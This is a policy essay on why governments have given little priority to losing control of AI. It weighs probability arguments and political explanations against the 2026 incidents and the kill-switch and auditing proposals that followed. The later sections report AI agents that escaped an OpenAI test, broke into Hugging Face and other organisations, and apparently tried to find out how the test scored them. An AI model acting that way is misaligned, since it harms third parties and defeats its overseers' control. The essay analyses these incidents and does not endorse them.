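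The campaign has led to some parliamentary action, including two Lords debates on superintelligence. In March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment, far fewer than had signed the statement, and the government has rejected shutdown powers. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, Sobel has also introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI drafted. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

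Signatures can still matter later. The evaluators describe a Friends of the Earth climate campaign that persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which took equally little effort, before Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. The campaign also got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs and built a coalition of more than a hundred organisations. If politicians defend positions they have taken in public, as the Danish experiment suggests, those who have signed may be reluctant to oppose regulation.

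ControlAI has mostly briefed backbenchers, who do not write government policy. The evaluators counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. They note that such meetings do not by themselves show undue influence. But if ministers hear mainly about AI's benefits, briefing backbenchers about its dangers will do little to change what the government does.

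### Disbelief, low priority or inaction

Most American national security officials who work on AI think loss of control is a real possibility within ten years, so disbelief does not explain why they have done so little about it. Low priority explains more, since they rank misuse as a higher threat. An official may think that people could well lose control of an AI system and still expect more harm from an enemy.

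Their answers suggest a failure to act more than a lack of concern. When asked about the main gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 percent named the speed of response and 48 percent named the legal framework. In written comments, participants said that the government had no agreed procedure for turning a warning sign into a decision, and no independent means of testing AI systems. Officials who lack a procedure, a test or legal powers may do nothing about a danger they take very seriously. If officials already rate the risk this high, perception alone cannot explain why they have not acted.

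Officials may think the danger is likely without dreading it. That would explain why they give it low priority better than why they lack the legal powers to address it, since a worried official cannot create those powers alone.

Some British politicians signed soon after learning about the risk, so they may have neglected it mainly because they had not heard of it or did not want to be the first to mention it. But disbelief may still be common among officials who do not work on AI. The ministers and committee chairs who control budgets and parliamentary time are rarely AI specialists, and neither the American survey nor the British briefings show what most of them believe.

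## Whether the neglect is an error

A psychological explanation assumes that officials are making a mistake, and they may not be. People have already turned pathogens into weapons and broken into networks, whereas until 2026 the case for worrying about loss of control rested mainly on argument. Governments also know some defences against misuse, such as vaccines, DNA screening and software patches. No government can deal with every danger at once, so it may be sensible to start with those it knows how to reduce.

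The point about defences can hold even if loss of control is the more likely disaster. The value of a precaution is roughly the chance of the disaster, times the damage, times the share of the risk the precaution removes. Suppose either disaster would do $1 trillion in damage, and the chance is 1 percent for an engineered epidemic and 3 percent for loss of control. If screening and vaccines remove 30 percent of the risk of an epidemic, they are worth $3 billion. If the best available controls on AI remove only 2 percent of the risk of losing control, they are worth $600 million.

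The same arithmetic supports funding research, because a method that removed 30 percent of the risk of losing control would be worth $9 billion. Governments have responded to this risk mostly with research and disclosure rules, which is close to the policy this argument supports, though they have spent little.

The need to ration attention is a weaker excuse. A nurse in a busy emergency room makes some patients wait, but only after assessing each of them. A government would likewise have to assess the risk of losing control of AI before ranking it below other business. But the American specialists surveyed in 2026 said their government had no independent means of testing AI systems.

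### Three quiet years

Whether the lack of past cases should reassure anyone depends partly on how long the record is. Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession estimates the chance of an event only from how often it has happened. Zabell (1989) explains in *The Rule of Succession* that an event that has occurred *r* times in *m* trials has a chance of (*r* + 1)/(*m* + 2) of occurring in the next one. After *n* years without the event, the chance for the next year is therefore 1/(*n* + 2).

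No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. After 80 years without an event, the rule gives a probability of 1/82, or about 1 percent, that one will occur in the next year. After three years without an event, it gives 1/5, or 20 percent. Someone who started counting when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would therefore get 20 percent at the end of 2025.

The rule rests on two assumptions. One is that the chance is the same every year and that what happens in one year does not affect another. The other is that, before the first year, every possible value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the true yearly chance is *p*, the chance of *n* quiet years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Weighting each value of *p* by this figure and taking the average gives

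∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He dated the start of history to 5,000 years earlier, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. According to Zabell, this has perhaps drawn him more ridicule than anything else he wrote. But Laplace added that someone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident. The rule is for people who know only the count of past outcomes, and officials know more than that about AI.

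The assumption about starting values is the most problematic. The rule gives any event a 50 percent chance of happening in the first year. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule would have given a 50 percent chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first year after two countries had nuclear weapons. The article suggests using 1/(*n* + *M* + 2) instead and choosing *M* to fit a reasonable starting estimate. If *M* is 50, the chance is 1.9 percent in the first year, 1.8 percent after three years without the event and 0.8 percent after 80.

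The 20 percent figure therefore mostly reflects an arbitrary starting point, so it is not a reason to think AI dangerous. Three quiet years should hardly change anyone's mind. An official who thought loss of control very unlikely in 2022 could reasonably still have thought so in 2025, but could not cite the quiet years as proof.

The answer also depends on the unit of time. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One counts a single quiet decade and gives the next decade a 67 percent chance of staying quiet, while the other counts ten quiet years and gives it 52 percent. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that gives the same answer whatever unit is used. After *T* years without an event, the chance of none in the next *t* years is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). By this formula, the chance of an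 event in the year after three quiet years is 25 percent. They warn that this is still too high if there is good reason to expect a long wait.

Neither formula suits a technology that keeps changing. Years when no AI system was able to escape provide no evidence about how likely a capable system is to escape. An official who starts counting in 1956, when researchers named the field of artificial intelligence, gets a probability of 1/72, or 1.4 percent, for 2026, but in most of those 70 years without an escape, no AI system could have copied itself anywhere. The lack of past cases leaves officials with weak evidence of danger, but that is no reason to conclude that AI is safe.

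### A record that only survivors can read

A long record of survival can be evidence that a risk is low. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending the species each year, the chance of lasting this long would be about one in a million. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) therefore concluded that the annual natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Their method cannot set a similar limit on the risk from dangers that earlier humans did not face.

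Reasoning from survival may be flawed, because no species can observe its own extinction in its past. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that historical records therefore make such disasters look rarer than they are. If a huge volcano erupted on 1,000 of 2,000 planets like Earth, and each eruption had a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, about 100 of those 1,000 planets would still have inhabitants. Together with the 1,000 planets that had no eruption, that makes 1,100 inhabited planets. Scientists who estimated the frequency of eruptions from the records on those planets would get one in eleven instead of one in two, which is 5.5 times too low.

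Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence that disasters are rare. Suppose a planet has survived ten periods in which such a volcano could have erupted. If eruptions struck in half of all periods, the chance of surviving all ten would be 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25 percent. If they struck in one period in eleven, it would be about 43 percent. The survivors should therefore favour the lower rate, and Thomas argues that over a long record this cancels the bias. He adds that a Martian who had watched the Earth throughout would have the same evidence about eruptions, even though she could have seen a fatal one and survived.

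If Thomas is right, a long record is a fair guide even to disasters that nobody would survive. But the effect he relies on is weak when the record is short. Ten periods of survival favour the lower rate by about 170 to one, while three favour it by less than five to one. Ćirković and colleagues were writing mainly about natural hazards. For AI, the shortness of the record matters more than the dispute.

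### How small a chance deserves attention

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price is a philosopher who helped to lead a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he has a professional interest in the subject. The principle follows from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. A precaution that costs $1 billion and is sure to work is worth taking against a $10 billion loss if the chance of the loss is above 10 percent. Against a $10 trillion loss, the same precaution is worth taking if the chance is above 0.01 percent.

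His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the booster rockets, warned that the seals could fail in cold weather. NASA officials objected to a delay, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven astronauts died. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. Engineers told Richard Feynman that the risk was about one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions, two of which ended in disaster.

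Price criticised a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called for an end to talk of a future AI doomsday, arguing that the journal's editors lacked the expertise to dismiss the danger. He suggests comparing AI that could threaten the human species with airlines, which have about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He therefore thinks that people who dismiss the danger bear a heavier burden of proof than people who raise it.

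An obvious objection is that this principle would justify alarm about anything. A stranger who threatens to destroy the world unless you hand over your wallet is almost certainly lying, but the principle would seem to oblige you to hand it over because the threatened harm is so large. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price concedes that the objection is reasonable, but answers that officials should rely on experts to decide which threats are credible. He also says that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

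That answer is partly fair, since many of the specialists surveyed gave estimates well above one in a thousand. But the dispute then returns to whether those estimates are any good. The answer also leaves out disasters that precautions might cause. If strict controls on AI delayed a cure for a deadly disease, or let a dictatorship build the most powerful systems first, the harm could be enormous too. Under the principle, officials would then have to worry about both acting and not acting.

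Officials should also be wary of very small estimates. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a calculation gives the chance of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose experts calculate a one-in-a-million risk, but there is a 1 percent chance that their argument is wrong, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about eleven in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

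A government could guard against both alarm and complacency by deciding in advance how much risk it will accept. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* criticises physicists who defended a collider experiment by saying that the risk of catastrophe seemed fairly low, without comparing that risk to any existing threshold. Even a one-in-100-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 expected deaths.

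The size of the "bang" also depends on whether it includes people who have not been born. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that common calculations greatly exaggerate the value of preventing extinction, partly because they ignore other dangers. For example, if other causes gave humanity a 1 percent chance of extinction every year, surviving AI would secure about a century on average, not millions of years. This weakens arguments that rest on distant generations but has little effect on Price's, because eight billion living people are enough to set a low bar.

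Price's principle supports investigating loss of control more clearly than it supports any particular law. Monitoring costs little, so a small chance of disaster justifies it. Justifying a licensing system that held back a whole industry would require a higher probability of disaster, or better evidence that the system would work.

### Doubts about the danger itself

Officials could also be right to give loss of control a low priority if the arguments for this risk are poor. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, looking for the assumptions that made the scenarios seem plausible.

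Many papers treated AI as a rival to humans and used tests and games to measure its progress. A considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar states, without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Papers commonly calculated dates and probabilities, which Bareis and colleagues think makes guesses look precise. Almost none discussed the money, chips, data centres and politics on which any future AI depends. The reviewers concluded that such risks are speculative worries rather than plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise.

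The criticism about consciousness is fair for papers whose arguments rely on AI being conscious, but loss of control does not require consciousness. The agent in the opening example only has to carry out a plan and copy files. Leaving out chips and money matters more, because a forecast made without considering them can easily place events too early. But knowing who owns the data centres would not settle whether the AI systems running in them will follow instructions.

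The review also has limits. It left out most of the preprints and company reports in which researchers describe experiments on AI agents, and its search ended before the incidents of 2026. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases do not cover all scientific views. They report most of their findings in words such as "many" and "few", so readers cannot tell exactly how common each weakness is. They also credit JD Vance's ties to technology investors with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policy, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris about opportunity rather than safety. The review shows that much of the academic case is weak, but it does not establish that the risk is small.

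### Biases that inflate fear

The psychology behind the argument can also make people too afraid. Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to ignore how unlikely a frightening event is. He asked law students what they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer from their drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, the median offer was $25 for the lower risk and $100 for a risk ten times as high. When he described it in gruesome detail, the median was $100 for either risk.

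Human extinction is so frightening that an official who has just pictured it might respond the same way to a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-10,000 chance. Dread, if officials feel it at all, would then make them too concerned about loss of control.

Fear can also spread without new evidence. In 1999 Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described "availability cascades", in which people who know little about a danger take other people's concern as evidence of it. Others express concern they do not feel, to avoid seeming callous. Each expression of concern makes the danger easier to bring to mind, which persuades more people. One of their examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a buried chemical dump. Alarm there in the late 1970s led the government to move hundreds of families and helped bring about a national law on toxic waste, although the extent of the harm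 to residents' health was disputed.

ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament spread in a somewhat similar way, since signatures came more easily once dozens of colleagues had signed. The signatories may still be right, because true beliefs can also spread through cascades. The same social pressure can also keep people quiet. If politicians avoid the subject for fear of ridicule, their colleagues will take the silence to mean there is nothing to worry about.

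Governments may have made this kind of error about the risks they do act on. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart argued that the United States spends far too much on preventing terrorism. They estimated that it was spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before the attacks of 2001. They assumed that the extra measures reduced losses by 45 percent, and that an attack like the failed car bombing of Times Square in 2010 would have cost $100 million. On those assumptions, the extra spending would be justified only if about 1,667 such attacks would happen every year without it ($75 billion ÷ (0.45 × $100 million)).

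If Mueller and Stewart are right, part of the gap in spending between misuse and loss of control comes from excessive attention to familiar enemies, and raising spending on loss of control to the level for misuse would repeat the mistake. But their conclusion depends on the size of the attack. Preventing an attack costing $1 trillion would justify the spending they criticize if the attack would otherwise happen once every six years. AI might make such attacks more likely than past terrorism suggests. Vaccines and stockpiles also help against natural epidemics, and Posner thought in 2004 that bioterrorism was neglected too.

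Biases can raise or lower officials' concern about a risk, so finding a bias does not show whether they worry too little or too much. Showing that would require an independent estimate of the risk, and there is no agreed estimate for loss of control over AI.

### Other causes of the same record

Governments already had agencies for biological and cyber threats when AI began to affect those threats, with staff and budgets to propose new measures soon after a scare. Health officials could extend existing rules on dangerous pathogens, and cybersecurity officials could add AI to the warnings they already issued. Few governments had anyone responsible for loss of control before Britain founded its AI institute in 2023. This difference explains much of the greater attention to biological and cyber threats without assuming that today's officials are biased. Memory of past attacks may still be the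 deeper cause, because governments created or expanded many of the agencies partly in response to them.

Company influence could also explain the difference. Strict controls on AI systems would burden AI developers, which have more to spend on lobbying than the DNA suppliers that pay for DNA screening. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing for the most powerful models and exposed developers to lawsuits. Governor Newsom vetoed it, then signed the lighter SB 53 a year later. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a nearly opposite claim, that the companies promote fear of future catastrophe to draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European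 Commission, repeated their warning about extinction in September 2023, praised voluntary rules moments later, and within months pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. His evidence is mostly this timing, and he admits that a coordinated plan is unlikely. Both accounts could be partly true if companies welcome talk of the risk but resist binding rules about it.

International competition gives governments another reason to hold back. Better DNA screening does not slow a country's AI companies, but limits on their most capable systems might let a rival overtake them. Vance raised this worry about China, and Nathan and Hyams's interviewees also blamed competition. Competition would explain why the European Union, with fewer leading AI companies to protect, addressed loss of control more fully than the American government did. It fits California less well, where several leading companies are based,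 although the state's law mainly requires disclosure.

If the psychological account is right, we would expect officials to act quickly after a vivid incident in which an AI system seemed to act like an enemy. The other explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the psychological account does not |
|---|---|
| Existing agencies | Governments act on loss of control once an agency is responsible for it, even without a memorable incident. After an incident, they mainly extend what existing agencies already do. |
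| Company influence | Rules succeed or fail according to what they cost AI companies, however alarmed officials are. |
| International competition | Governments accept limits when rivals accept them too, even without an incident. If rivals refuse, an incident changes little. |

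## The AI incidents of 2026 as a test

In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents had escaped from a test at OpenAI and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and code. Officials could now remember a real case in which software seemed to act on its own. If they had neglected the risk of losing control of AI because they lacked such a case, we would expect them to have begun acting on it. How much action to expect depends on what governments usually do after an alarming event.

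### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book on how issues reach a government's agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that he described policymaking as three streams: problems that compete for attention, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, which shifts with elections and the public mood. A new law becomes possible when someone joins a problem to a ready policy while the politics are favourable, an opportunity Kingdon called a window. For example, a burst dam may lead to an inspection law if an engineer already has a draft and the governor wants to be seen to act. If there is no draft, people may lose interest before anyone writes one.

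Kingdon counted disasters, powerful symbols and a policymaker's own experiences as focusing events. In 1997 Thomas Birkland narrowed the term to sudden, fairly rare events that harm a particular place or group, or reveal a possible harm to it, and that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. He called them "potential" focusing events because nobody can predict how much attention one will attract. The Hugging Face intrusion fits his definition well.

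Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most such events changed which issues dominated the agenda. They lead to new laws less reliably. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that opportunities for policy change tend to arise from accumulated experience of a problem rather than from single events. They add that many new policies after a disaster only send more money to existing institutions.

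Some of the best figures come from mass shootings in the United States. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) found that state legislators introduced 15 percent more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state. The shootings had no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened restrictions, but in states with Republican legislatures, the number that loosened them doubled. Poliquin later said the data covered more than 20,000 bills and nearly 3,200 laws from 1990 to 2014, so fewer than one bill in six became law. In his view, each party used the shootings to propose policies it already supported.

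Research on natural disasters found a similar result. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the disasters that 85 countries suffered between 2007 and 2011 with later changes in their policies for reducing disaster risk. Countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters improved their policies no more than the others. The governments rated their own progress, which is a weak measure. Floods and shootings are also familiar dangers, so officials may learn little from one more, while they could learn a good deal from the first incident of a new kind. Still, the record suggests that the Hugging Face intrusion would bring more attention and more bills, but few laws.

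### What the psychological account predicts

Once real cases exist, the premises about memory, enemies and familiar dangers lead to four predictions.

- Attention to loss of control jumps, because officials now have a case to remember.
- Officials are more alarmed when an AI system appears to pursue a purpose of its own than when the same damage looks like a fault.
- Their responses resemble those they already make to familiar threats, such as cyberattack and biological weapons.
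- Interest fades if no further incidents occur, as interest in flood insurance did.

Officials' attention alone would be weak support for an account meant to explain their actions. They can worry about a danger without proposing anything, and most of what they propose never becomes law.

### July and August

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the intrusion into Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, and they reached test solutions in Hugging Face's database. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

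Anthropic similarly disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a working way to slow or shut them down, and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order its use. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the triggers include a loss-of-control event and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

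The draft text of the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The press presented the bill as a response to the attack, but memory of it cannot have prompted the draft. The bill's sponsors had a policy ready when the problem arrived, much as Kingdon's theory describes.

The bill might not apply to a repeat of the intrusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The intrusion began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

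In early August, the executive branch introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. The review's terms were still unclear a month later.

### September

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He had given up his equity in Anthropic, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action.

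The broadcaster CNA noted that this reaction was broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI company staff, and that it included legislators who were not often forceful in debates about AI. Republican senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion seven weeks after the company disclosed it. Republican representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of Congress on AI. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI said they agreed.

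The politicians who controlled the agenda were less concerned. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump had called the issue a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves and a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the commerce committee, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Six days later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November election had almost gone. By 29 September, the talks between Cruz and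 Klobuchar had stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on the bill.

That same day, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess the safety of AI systems. The accord is voluntary, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

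Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding shutdown powers to a British cybersecurity bill. Hale (2026) reported on 14 September, in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, that the government had rejected the idea. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, ministers argued that Britain could not simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere. Ministers could doubt that shutdown powers would work and still take the danger seriously.

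### The election and after

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them a majority of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They take control in January, but Trump can veto their bills. If every member voted, they would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

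In the weeks after the election, representatives from both parties formed a House caucus on AI safety, which had more than two dozen members by the start of December. It plans to quickly assess the causes of AI malfunctions and inform Congress's response.

California went further. After the agents' attacks, Governor Newsom convened a panel of four experts, which reported on 18 November. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the panel's main proposal, that state officials should be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The panel also wanted the state to license independent auditors and cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The same week, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over attacks by its agents. From 7 December,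 legislators can introduce bills based on the recommendations, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put incident reporting and shutdown powers into law.

In Washington, the kill switch bill was still in committee in late November. An Associated Press report of 4 December, which WPXI published as *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, described several bills and drafts but said there was no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

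### Attention jumped, but late

Attention to loss of control rose sharply in 2026, as the psychological account predicts, and so did the number of proposals. Besides the kill switch bill, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had a bill under which the Energy Department would test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. In September Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which it defines partly by a system's ability to keep running when someone tries to shut it down.

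The timing is harder to explain. The largest reaction came in September, after one man's warning. If officials mainly lacked a case to remember, it should have come in July, when they got one.

Other employees had spoken out before Coxon, but those who did so before July had no incident of this kind to cite. In July there was an incident but no comparable warning from an insider, and officials responded with one prominent bill and some letters to OpenAI. The surge came when officials had both an incident and an insider's warning. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) quotes Kingdon's view that a symbol catches on when it captures something people already sense vaguely. Kingdon's example was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. Coxon's resignation may have given legislators a simple way to express a worry that began with the summer's incidents.

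The delay may have other causes. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* quotes Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, as saying that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. If so, they had lacked information more than memories, as ControlAI assumed when it briefed British politicians. A researcher who gives up money to speak is also easier to believe than a company with products to sell. Coxon also named people to blame. He accused companies of knowingly risking other people's lives, which is much closer to an intended harm than a failed test is.

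These explanations can all be partly true. Together they suggest that a real case made officials more willing to listen, but that officials still needed someone to tell them what the case meant.

### Rogue agents or a badly configured test

Many reports attributed agency to the AI systems involved. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that a "rogue" agent had sent a wake-up call, and Lieu said that powerful systems could resist human intervention.

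Others saw a more ordinary failure. The TechRadar article, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that no model went rogue in any dramatic sense, either in Anthropic's incidents or in a flood of malicious software packages in May that researchers attributed to OpenAI's agents. A misconfiguration had left Anthropic's supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet, and staff had told the models that they were in a simulation. The article recommends that companies limit what each agent can reach, so that they can cut off one agent without shutting down everything else.

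A faulty boundary better explains how the agents reached other companies' systems than what they did there. The test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion prompted OpenAI's models to look for advanced ways to break into systems, so they did the kind of thing the engineers had asked for, but to a target nobody had approved. METR judged that the models were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, so they had a purpose, though hardly a hostile one.

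The incident also meets only part of the definition of loss of control. The agents acted against the intentions of the people responsible for them. OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably behind the attack only a week after it ended, so it could not have corrected their behaviour during that week. Once it knew, it moved to contain them. An official could fairly call this a brief and partial loss of control, or a serious mistake in running a test.

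It is impossible to tell from these events whether talk of rogue agents added to the alarm. Hawley, Blumenthal and California's attorney general all pursued OpenAI, while Anthropic's incidents seem to have drawn less attention. That would fit the prediction, since Anthropic's incidents came with a mundane explanation. But they also became public later, when the news was less surprising, and may have involved fewer agents.

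Officials who spoke of rogue AI have so far still held the developer responsible, despite the fear that an AI's visible agency would shift blame away from its developer. They addressed their letters to OpenAI, and the lawsuit was also against OpenAI.

### Familiar threats and a familiar enemy

The bill with the most powerful sponsors, Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune, aimed to address catastrophic risks from nuclear or biological threats that AI makes possible, according to the Hindustan Times article republished from the *Wall Street Journal*. About two months after AI agents had broken into a company on their own initiative, leading senators were working on a bill that people explained in terms of weapons. The kill switch bill does address loss of control, but Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) described it as a response to the cybersecurity threats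 that advanced models pose.

This supports the prediction about familiar threats, with some reservations. The senators had not published their text, so the bill may cover more than the description suggests. They may also have chosen the examples most likely to win votes, in which case what mattered was which threats their colleagues found familiar. Several other proposals name loss of control, including one from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, which would require developers to report it promptly. The choice of Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce to run the various schemes fits the explanation based on existing agencies just as well.

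Stronger evidence comes from a different story. In late October the *New York Times* reported that American officials believed a woman close to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Her former employer, a data centre company in Singapore, already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted AI chips to China. On 16 November, as Lau and colleagues describe, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power on such chips abroad. By the end of the month, both Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

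So the government issued a binding rule within three weeks of a story about a foreign rival, but none on loss of control in more than four months. Johnson, who had wanted AI companies to regulate themselves, was willing to restrict what one of the industry's largest companies could sell. Premise 3 would lead us to expect this. But the Commerce Department already had the power to control exports, officials may have been preparing the rule before the story broke, and members of Congress had drafted several chip bills earlier. Competition with China would produce the same contrast even if officials felt no particular alarm about enemies.

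### Too early to see interest fade

The prediction that interest fades when incidents stop recurring has not been tested, because the incidents continued. Rep. Ted Lieu said on 6 August that continuing attacks by AI agents made his bill more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In September, Anthropic added to its account of its own incidents. An AP-NORC poll that month found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and in December Sanders was still calling it a national emergency.

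The Senate talks collapsed within three weeks of Coxon's warning, and the senators blamed disagreement over the bill. This is closer to what the economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 than to a simple loss of interest. He argued that public concern declines as people come to see what they would have to give up for a solution. Members of Congress still disagree, for example, about whether federal rules should replace stricter state ones.

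Birkland looked for the effects of an event over the two years that followed it. By that standard, it will be too early to judge the effects of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion until July 2028. The Oil Pollution Act became law almost seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and the same interval after the intrusion ends in December 2027.

For now, the psychological account does worst at explaining the record on binding law. The closest thing to a binding response is in California, where Newsom brought forward laws that create a register of AI auditors and set standards for them. The Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 also killed nobody, yet federal officials imposed binding rules on pipelines within the month. But a criminal gang carried out that attack, it cut off fuel supplies that millions of people used, and the agency responsible for responding already had the power to issue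 orders. Any of these differences could explain the slower response in 2026.

### What else changed in 2026

Attention to AI might have risen that autumn even without the incidents. The whole House and a third of the Senate faced an election on 3 November, and Democrats could use the issue against a president who had dismissed it. Many of them said they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won.

Voters' concerns about AI were also mixed with other concerns. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two, the result doesn't show how many voters had loss of control in mind. Voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, which many people dislike for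 their demands on land, water and electricity. Others worried about jobs. A politician who promised in October to "do something about AI" could have meant any of these concerns.

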